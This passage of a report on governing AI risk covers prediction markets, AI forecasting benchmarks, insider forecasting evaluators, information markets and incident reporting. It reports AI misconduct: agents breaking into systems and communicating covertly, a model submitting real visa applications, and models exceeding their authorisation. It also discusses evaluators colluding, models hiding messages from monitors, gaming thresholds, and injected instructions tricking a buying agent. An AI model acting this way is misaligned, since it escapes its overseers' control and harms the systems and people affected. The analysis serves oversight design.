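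Critics thought it immoral to profit from killings and feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. Hanson has replied that the stakes were too small to pay for terrorism, and that a terrorist who traded would give intelligence agencies a warning. His first point is fair, though it would not hold for today's exchanges. His second is less convincing, because a terrorist could also trade to mislead them. The market never opened, so nobody knows whether its forecasts would have been accurate.

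The moral objection applies even when no trader causes harm. Senator John Curtis, a sponsor of a new bill on such contracts, argues that nobody should have a financial incentive to profit from terrorism, war or another person's death, according to This Week in Gambling. Defenders can answer that life insurance already pays out on death. But since 1774 British law has required people who insure a life to have a real interest in it, because gamblers had been taking out policies on strangers. By that standard, only buyers who would be hurt by an AI break-in, such as a company that would lose customers, have a respectable reason to buy a contract on one.

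The objection is strongest for contracts on named people or particular attacks, where the victims' families can see strangers celebrating. It is much weaker for contracts on the number of computer break-ins. A government that wants to estimate the probability of mass death can also use a forecasting panel, whose members earn money for accuracy whether or not anyone dies.

### American law in late 2026

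Federal law lets the CFTC block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law, if the agency finds the contract contrary to the public interest. The CFTC can add similar activities by rule. The law firm Cahill says the agency's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, so nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute.

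On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency must start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing and has 90 days to issue an order. If it does not issue one, the contract can stay. No category of contract is automatically illegal, but the CFTC expects to reject the "overwhelming majority" of those that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

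The word "directly" leaves room for contracts on related questions. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal for the rule, treats a contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, as involving war. It does not treat a contract on how much oil passes through the strait that way, even though a war would change the amount. The agency also conceded that it cannot force an exchange to suspend a contract during a review, so people may trade a contract for three months before the CFTC forbids it.

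Congress may remove some of this discretion. On November 19 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar federally regulated exchanges from listing contracts that refer to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death. The bill passed by voice vote, according to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act, banning prediction-market wagers on war* (2026). Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* that no earlier bill on the industry had passed either chamber. The House has until January 3 to approve it.

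The federal government and the states also disagree about who regulates the exchanges. More than a dozen states have acted against Kalshi for allegedly breaking their gambling laws, as The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026) reports. The CFTC and the Justice Department have responded by suing several states, including Utah, Arkansas and Louisiana. Courts have given conflicting rulings. In October the CFTC proposed to include event contracts in its definition of a swap, a type of federally regulated financial contract, according to Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026).

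The dispute is mainly about sports, but it affects AI contracts too. Sports account for most of the trading, so if the states won, the exchanges could lose much of the income that lets them run small markets on subjects such as AI.

Other countries are often stricter. Singapore and Australia blocked Polymarket in 2025 as unlicensed gambling, and Romania blacklisted it the same year. So Australians could not easily have traded on the Medicare breach. Britain licenses betting exchanges, but since 2019 its financial regulator has banned firms from selling ordinary consumers binary options, which pay a fixed sum on a yes-or-no outcome, much as event contracts do.

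### Whether an exchange could list an AI disaster

The answer depends on how the contract defines the disaster. The table shows how the CFTC's new rule and the Senate's bill would likely apply to five possible contracts. These readings can't be certain, because neither text was written with AI accidents in mind.

| The contract pays if | CFTC rule | DEATH BETS Act, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
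| terrorists use an AI model to kill 100 people | Almost certain rejection | Banned |
| an AI accident kills a million people | Unclear, since an accident may fall outside all five categories | Unclear, since the bill refers to "an individual's death" |
| an official body confirms a break-in by an AI agent | Possible review as illegal activity | Probably allowed |
| California reports more than 20 critical AI safety incidents in a year | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
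| an AI model passes a set score on a hacking test | Allowed | Allowed |

The break-in contract is a borderline case because the break-in may not count as illegal activity. American hacking law generally punishes people who gain access intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its model to enter the Medicare portal. If the CFTC nevertheless treated the break-in as illegal, it would weigh the contract's value for hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and misuse of confidential information. The risk of misuse would be high in a market that worked because employees traded on incident logs.

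An exchange would have the least legal trouble with contracts on test scores and official counts, for the same reason that the CFTC would accept one on oil shipments. A government that wanted a market on catastrophe itself would probably need Congress to create an exception, and legislators have little reason to propose one after the 2003 backlash against the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market.

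## AI systems as forecasters and as buyers of information

A government that cannot get a legal, well-traded prediction market on an AI disaster can ask an AI system for a probability instead. By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as the best people, but nobody has shown that these systems can forecast catastrophes. AI could also make it easier to sell secret findings, because an AI agent can read a finding, decide whether to buy it, and forget it if it doesn't.

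### ForecastBench

Early claims that language models could match expert forecasters did not hold up well. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, describe the main flaws in the supporting studies. Some used too few questions, some asked about events covered in the models' training data, and some let the models find articles online that were written after the event. Organisers can avoid the last two problems by asking only about events that have not happened yet.

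The Forecasting Research Institute built ForecastBench on this principle. Its software gathers "market questions" from sites such as Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, and generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. AI systems forecast a new set every two weeks. As the answers become known, the institute calculates each system's Brier score, where lower is better.

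People have taken part only once, in July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions. According to Lee and colleagues, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public's median forecast scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122.

AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Forecasting Research Institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, so their score differed from their earlier 0.096 only because the scoring method had changed.

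The Forecasting Research Institute had expected AI to match superforecasters in late 2026, but in July it announced that AI had likely done so. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the leading system, from Cassi AI, which breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In April, the best AI still trailed them on those questions, scoring about 0.059 to their 0.039 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

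"Parity" here means only that a test found no statistically significant difference between the two. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 per cent of the time. The results are also compatible with the system being somewhat better or worse. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, so their results fit equal accuracy less well.

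Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a human baseline from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to say this, since it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that the baseline is out of date. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters may well do better this time, because many forecasters now use AI for research.

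An AI system could also outscore human forecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one participant's warning that, with enough attempts, some system eventually will. Suppose ten systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each has a 10 per cent chance of finishing above them. If their results are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will.

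Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price with each question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, covers the 527 forecasters tested by August 11. Of those with enough settled market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Copying the price would therefore have scored about as well as Cassi's system or the superforecasters. A regulator asking about an unreleased model would usually have no market price to copy.

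### Tournaments against people

Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, developers enter forecasting programs, or "bots", and paid professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions. Metaculus compares a team of the best bots with the team of professionals. In the table, a score of 0 would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

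| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on December 1. They are the best current comparison, and they show a near tie. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. The result also depends heavily on which bots are chosen, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027, which now looks reasonable.

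On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals. Anyone can enter, so the human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions cover only about four months. Entrants score highest by staying close to the right answer for longest, which favours a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring 2026 Cup.

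AI forecasts are also much cheaper and faster. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, whereas one from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could therefore ask thousands of questions and repeat them every day. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

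### Questions that AI forecasters find harder

Governments often need conditional forecasts, which differ from those in the tournaments because they predict what will happen if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Researchers at the institute thought the systems had improved since then but were still worse than superforecasters.

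AI might eventually help separate cause from correlation, which ordinary conditional forecasts do not do. A forecaster could list ten yes-or-no facts that might affect both a policy and its result, then give a probability for every combination. This would take 1,024 forecasts, which is too many for a person but easy for a program. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

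Forecasts about AI itself have been poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) that year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the forecasters' many underestimates. It also reports that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates without working out the consequences. A regulator that relied on such forecasts might get its warnings late.

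### Abaluck's proposal for forecasts from inside companies

The forecasters in these tournaments use mostly public information. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes letting AI systems forecast from inside frontier developers. Many existing safety policies require action once a model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck wants regulators to act before that, on a forecast of harm. His June 2026 proposal works as follows:

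1. A government agency, or a body it hires, builds several AI evaluators from different companies' models. It does not tell developers which models it uses.
2. Developers above a certain size give the evaluators read-only access to their code, training runs and research notes.
3. Each evaluator separately estimates the probability of specified harms within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer's current plans go ahead. It also forecasts minor events that happen more often.
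4. The evaluators run in a secure environment with no outgoing network connection. Only their probabilities, and sealed explanations for the regulator, leave it.
5. A rule fixed in advance combines the probabilities into one headline figure.
6. If that figure crosses a threshold, the developer pauses frontier development while people audit its safety. Work restarts when the forecast risk of restarting has fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

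Abaluck leaves the choice of threshold to later work. He suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the separate risks, but this could understate the total risk. If three independent disasters have chances of 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the highest is 3 per cent, but the chance of at least one happening is almost 6 per cent.

Each forecast has to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. Abaluck lists five parts it must contain and gives an example about GPT-7, an imagined future model.

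| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI opens GPT-7 to developers generally before June 1, 2028, without stronger biological safeguards such as customer checks and tiered access |
| The outcome and its severity | A biological incident in which AI assisted kills at least 1 million people |
| The deadline | June 1, 2029 |
| The place and population | People anywhere in the world |
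| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

The last part would be the hardest to settle, because investigators would have to find out what the attackers had asked GPT-7 and whether they could have carried out the attack without it. The regulator also would not learn how much each safeguard would help, because the forecast is only for GPT-7 without safeguards. Abaluck accepts that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which one.

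### Testing the proposal

Disasters are rare, so Abaluck would first check the evaluators on frequent minor events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and small security incidents. The evaluators should beat public markets and superforecasters on these questions, since they have inside information. Until the evaluators have proved accurate, the regulator would also consult superforecasters from time to time. A month before the parity announcement, Abaluck's analysis of ForecastBench found that the best language models matched the public's median forecast but still trailed superforecasters.

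Such checks need many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that about 350 settled forecasts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's, and that an advantage of 0.01 would take roughly 1,400. If 30 questions settled each month, a regulator would need about a year to detect the larger advantage and almost four years to detect the smaller one. By then the regulator would probably have replaced the models its evaluators run on.

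Accurate forecasts of minor events would not show that the evaluators can estimate the probability of a disaster. Suppose they estimate a 1 per cent annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and the true chance is 0.1 per cent. Ten years without an attack would be 90 per cent likely under their estimate and 99 per cent likely under the true figure, so it would be only weak evidence against them. An evaluator that predicts release dates well has learned about the company's plans, but it may have no information about the terrorists on whom a biological attack would depend.

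The pause also prevents anyone from checking the high forecast that triggered it, because the evaluator was forecasting what would happen if the developer continued. The regulator could score only the forecasts that were too low to trigger a pause, so a developer that had lost months of work could fairly ask what evidence supported the high ones.

Collusion is a risk because the evaluators are themselves advanced AI models. A model under examination could offer an evaluator something in return for a low forecast. Abaluck proposes using models from several sources, keeping their identities secret and responding harshly to any sign of communication. But only a few companies make models good enough for the job, so a developer could often guess which ones the regulator was using. The evaluators would also read code and notes partly written by the developer's own models, which could leave messages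 there. OpenAI's agents already communicated where they were not supposed to before the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators can also agree without colluding. If they were trained on much the same text, they may all overlook the same danger, and five low forecasts would then provide little more evidence than one.

Developers might hide information to avoid a pause. Abaluck proposes regular audits of the information evaluators receive, large fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. These penalties would deter some companies, but staff could still discuss their worst problems by phone. Models might also hide code from the evaluators, and Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely. Even so, AI evaluators could read far more of a company's records than the few human evaluators who now work inside developers.

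The proposal handles trade secrets better. A probability in whole per cent can take only 101 values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information. An evaluator that reported on 20 harms at four horizons every day would send out about 67 bytes a day, less than a line of text and too little to leak a developer's code. The sealed explanations could contain much more, so the regulator would have to guard them closely. Rivals could also infer from a sudden rise in one company's figure that it had made a breakthrough, which is a reason to delay publishing the figures. The companies that supply the evaluators have secrets as well, and might not want copies of their models running in somebody else's building.

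Abaluck's evaluators seem worth trying because they would cost little and could watch every developer continuously. But the evidence doesn't yet justify letting their forecasts stop a company's work automatically. A regulator could start by using them to decide what people should investigate.

### The buyer's inspection problem

AI evaluators need a developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. Some outsiders also have useful information they might sell, such as a fault that a security researcher has found in a developer's safeguards. But any sale faces the inspection paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. The buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until she sees it, and once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay for it.

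An example with invented figures shows how it can block a useful sale. A regulator thinks there is a 3 per cent chance that a developer's safeguards contain a serious fault, which would do $20 million of harm, so the expected harm is $600,000. An audit would find and fix any fault but costs $1 million, so the regulator doesn't order one. A researcher has evidence that raises the chance to 30 per cent and the expected harm to $6 million. She wants $500,000 for it.

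Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh define the value of information by comparing two decisions, both judged in the light of that information:

value = expected result of the best decision with the information − expected result of the decision made without it − price

With the evidence, the regulator's best decision is to order the audit, which costs $1 million. Without the evidence, the regulator would do nothing and face an expected loss of $6 million. The evidence is therefore worth $5 million, or $4.5 million after subtracting its price.

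The regulator can't know this in advance. If only one such offer in 50 is genuine and the rest are worthless, unseen evidence is worth $100,000 on average, so the regulator refuses to pay $500,000. If the researcher shows the evidence first, the regulator can order the audit and pay her nothing. If it offers everyone $100,000, only people with worthless evidence will come forward.

### An agent that forgets

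A buyer can let an AI agent read a secret and then delete the agent's memory of it, whereas a person cannot reliably forget what they have read. The regulator could give an agent a budget and describe the decision the regulator has to make. Sellers would show the agent their evidence and state their prices. The agent would buy whatever was worth the money, pass it to the regulator, and forget the rest. In the example, it would pay the researcher $500,000, and both sides would gain.

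Martin Weiss, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar, where language-model agents bought and sold information on behalf of others to answer questions. Agents gave better answers when they could inspect information before buying it and when they had larger budgets. The researchers also found biases that led some models to buy irrationally, and tested ways to reduce them. These results support the basic idea, but the simulated sellers had no real secrets to lose.

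An agent that reads the evidence can still be misled by what the seller leaves out. Suppose the researcher knows that the developer repaired most of the fault last week, so the true chance of serious harm is only 4 per cent. The expected harm is $800,000, which is less than the cost of an audit, so the evidence is worthless, but she can still earn $500,000 by keeping quiet about the repair.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's 2026 design deals with this by letting the agent shop for advice about its purchases:

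1. The agent receives the researcher's evidence and asks the market whether it should buy it.
2. Other sellers, including the developer, offer information that bears on this choice.
3. A second agent inspects those offers and can ask the market about them in turn, down to a fixed number of levels.
4. The agents make the deepest purchases first, and whatever they buy stays available for every later decision.

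The developer could now sell proof of the repair for a small sum, and the first agent would turn the researcher down.

The fourth step matters because a fact bought for one decision may change another. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of a diner choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the second fact only to judge whether the first is worth buying, and then discards it, the diner will eat rice instead of boiled legumes, the best meal.

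They prove that a buyer can expect, before the offers are known, to do at least as well with this method as with any other that uses only information she has paid for. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and reasons perfectly about probabilities, which language models do not do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have also built a working server for such a market but have not shown how well it performs with real buyers and sellers.

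A related scheme that rewards AI models for useful information has a weakness. A true claim may never come out if a rival can easily cast doubt on it and answering the doubt takes a lot of work. A regulator's market could have the same problem, because a developer has many engineers who can produce objections and an independent researcher may not have the resources to answer them.

### Selling risk findings to a regulator

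Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that private laboratories could use such a market to sell product inspections to customers. If a regulator bought assessments of AI models this way, assessors would have less reason to please developers, because developers would no longer pay them. The sellers would mostly be outside researchers, testing companies and victims of break-ins. Developers' employees would seldom be free to sell what they know, so they would still need whistleblower protection.

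Software companies already buy security findings without using forgetful agents, through "bug bounty" programmes. A researcher reports a flaw first and trusts the company to pay, because a company that cheats will receive fewer reports in future. A regulator could build the same reputation for paying. An agent that forgets would be most useful to sellers who didn't yet trust the regulator, or whose findings were worth much more than the usual reward.

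Forgetting could also be dangerous. If the agent read proof of an ongoing break-in but could not afford to buy it, the regulator would delete a warning that might have protected the victims. The regulator could instead reserve the right to keep evidence of an emergency for a fixed fee. Some sellers would stay away for fear of getting less than their asking price, but that seems better than discarding urgent warnings.

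The agent may also be unable to tell real evidence from a forged log, or a seller might hide instructions in a file that trick the agent into paying. A regulator could reduce both risks by paying $100,000 at once and the rest only if the audit found a fault. The honest researcher's evidence implies only a 30 per cent chance of a fault, so the second payment would have to be about $1.33 million for her to receive $500,000 on average. A forger, whose target has the usual 3 per cent chance of a fault, would expect about $140,000. That is still a good return on a fake, so the regulator would do better to pay less at the start and more after the audit.

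## From a warning to a decision

A forecast, an inspection or an incident report makes a difference only if it reaches someone with the authority to act, that person trusts it, and a response is ready. Each of these conditions went unmet at least once in 2026. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread in an inbox for public tips, Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking METR's findings, and OpenAI's automatic shut-off failed after its alarm had worked.

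### When a warning justifies action

An official with a credible warning still has to decide whether acting is worth the cost. A simple rule is to act if

p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of harm if the government does nothing, L is the loss the harm would cause, r is the share of the expected harm that the action would prevent, and C is the cost of the action.

Suppose a regulator receives a forecast that a developer's next training run has a 2 per cent chance of producing agents that break into hospital computers and do $5 billion of damage. The regulator could order the developer to keep the run offline until it has repaired its monitoring. The order would cost $40 million and prevent 60 per cent of the expected harm:

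0.02 × $5 billion × 0.6 = $60 million

That is more than $40 million, so the regulator should issue the order. The break-even value of p is C / (L × r), which is $40 million / $3 billion, or about 1.3 per cent.

Knowing the break-even point, here 1.3 per cent, helps when experts disagree. If one forecaster says 2 per cent and another says 20, the regulator should act either way and need not pay to find out who is right. Better forecasts are worth buying when some of the estimates fall below the break-even point.

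Delay usually reduces r. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026 for the United Nations, warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. If the regulator waits a month and the order then prevents only 20 per cent of the harm, the break-even probability rises to 4 per cent, so the regulator would need a forecast with a higher probability of harm to justify the same order.

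The rule also treats a $5 billion loss as ten times as bad as a $500 million one. But a government may reasonably pay more than the rule implies to avoid a disaster from which its country could not recover.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous events are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of training runs are dangerous. A monitoring system flags 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

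| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are real. Safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the safe runs produces more alarms than all the dangerous runs do.

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. If every dangerous run would cause the hospital disaster, a 15 per cent chance is far above the break-even point of 1.3 per cent, and the regulator should keep the run offline after any alarm. But if the regulator's only option were to halt all the developer's work at a cost of $1 billion, the break-even point would be 33 per cent, and a single alarm would not justify the halt.

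A second check can raise confidence in an alarm. If it has the same error rates as the first system and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77 per cent of the confirmed alarms will be real. It will also dismiss nine dangerous runs that the first system had caught. If the reviewers reread the same logs with the same assumptions, they will repeat many of the first system's mistakes and the gain will be much smaller.

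### Automatic tripwires and human review

A tripwire is a threshold for a reading or probability, fixed in advance, that triggers a set response when crossed. Abaluck's proposal for an automatic pause is one example. Tripwires are fast, which matters when an AI agent can break into a system within an hour. They also commit officials to a response before anyone knows which company it will hurt, which leaves less room for lobbying.

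A company that sets its own threshold can still dispute whether it has crossed that threshold, as Anthropic could with its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Someone other than the developer should therefore do the measuring. Even then, a developer that knows it must stop work if a model scores 50 on a test can train the model to score 49.

Market prices make especially poor tripwires because they are cheap to manipulate. If a government promised to halt a developer's work once the break-in contract reached 30 cents, a rival might need to lose only a few thousand dollars to push the price that high. Other traders could correct the price later, but the halt would already have begun.

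Human reviewers can notice that a price jumped because of one large bet, or that a model failed a test because the software crashed. However, they are slow, and companies can put pressure on them. An official who has seen 495 false alarms may also stop reading the next ones carefully. A regulator could combine the two methods:

1. An alarm automatically triggers a cheap, reversible response, such as cutting a training run's internet access.
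2. A named official reviews the case within 48 hours, using evidence that did not contribute to the alarm.
3. The restriction stays in force until the official lifts it in writing and gives reasons.
4. A longer or costlier halt needs confirmation from a second source and a decision by someone more senior.

The third step prevents an overworked or nervous official from ending a restriction by doing nothing. The regulator should also make developers practise the shutdown, so that they find any faults in it before an emergency.

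### Who carries findings to governments

Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to a UN panel finding reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Their governments therefore depend on other bodies for such readings.

| Body | Mandate | Pace | Access to private information | Results by late 2026 |
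|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies | Yearly, with shorter updates | Mostly published evidence | Full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Assess civilian AI without prescribing policies | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects | No power to demand company records | A preliminary report and a brief on the Hugging Face attack |
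| National AI institutes | Test models and advise their own governments | Often before a model's release | Some unreleased models, by agreement | Test results, trend reports and technical guidance |
| US–China incident channel | Alert the other government to serious incidents | Meant to be immediate | Whatever each government decides to pass on | No confirmation by mid-November that it was working |

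Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contribute. It gives officials in different countries the same summary of the research, so it is a good reference for what is known. But it comes out once a year, which is too infrequent for warnings about a particular training run.

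The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to the panel's announcement *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel released the announcement with its first brief on September 21, ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

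The panel concluded in its brief that stopping the attack gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. It blamed neglected cybersecurity, but was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Ten weeks is quick for an international body, but OpenAI and METR had published their own investigations by then, so the panel was mainly interpreting public evidence.

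The panel's independence is in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, claimed that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. This is one outlet's account, but it shows why such a panel should publish its members' interests before anyone asks.

National institutes have closer access to the models, but they can lose it quickly, even at the request of an allied government. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Washington asked Anthropic, OpenAI and others to withhold models from the UK AI Security Institute, one of the world's most experienced testing bodies. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.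 The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the news of the reversal to a Telegraph report of October 11.

The incident channel is the only one of the four that would connect rival governments. After President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the White House announced both the channel and a regular dialogue on AI risks, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The announcement did not include a start date, the types of incidents covered or the information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the channel but did not say whether it was running, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade,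 SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Specialists disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by October, so Triolo's threshold could produce a steady flow of alerts, while Chan's could produce hardly any. A low threshold would give staff on both sides regular practice, but it would also show each government where the other's systems were weak.

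Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Without them, a government could learn about an accident from its rival before hearing from its own companies.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so officials in either country would have little to point to if the other side broke it.

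In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, called instead for a permanent international organisation that would set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Governments are still far from creating one. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that a November summit in Barbados ended with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asking states to begin discussions on managing AI risks.

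### Decisions that information changed

Two of the clearest cases in 2026 involved OpenAI's Astra models. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1, the company confirmed the "critical" rating, and two days later it began releasing Astra with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

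In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

In both cases, OpenAI held the test results and made the decision. This allowed a quick response but left the public relying on one company's judgement of its own risks. If the developer in the hospital example would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, keeping the run offline would be worth $6 million to it. That is much less than the $40 million cost, so the developer would carry on. OpenAI's two decisions show that a company will sometimes accept a delay anyway, but we can't tell from them how often companies see similar results and continue, because outsiders would seldom hear about it.

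In October, a company's disclosure changed what a government did. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but found the real form on the State Department's website when the copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

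The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Within days it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training.

It is unclear how binding the new duty is. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presented it as a requirement, and the task force called reporting a national security duty. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the original report mentioned no penalties and no way of checking compliance. About a week later, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's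 *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has until early February 2027 to make its recommendations. A fairly harmless incident got the government's attention within days, but the government demanded reports before anyone had designed a system to receive them.

### A warning that managers overruled

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* shows how a warning can fail even when experts give it in time. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared the rubber seals in the boosters would not work properly in the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

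The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the senior NASA officials who approved the launch had not known about the engineers' objections. Managers between the engineers and these officials had softened the information.

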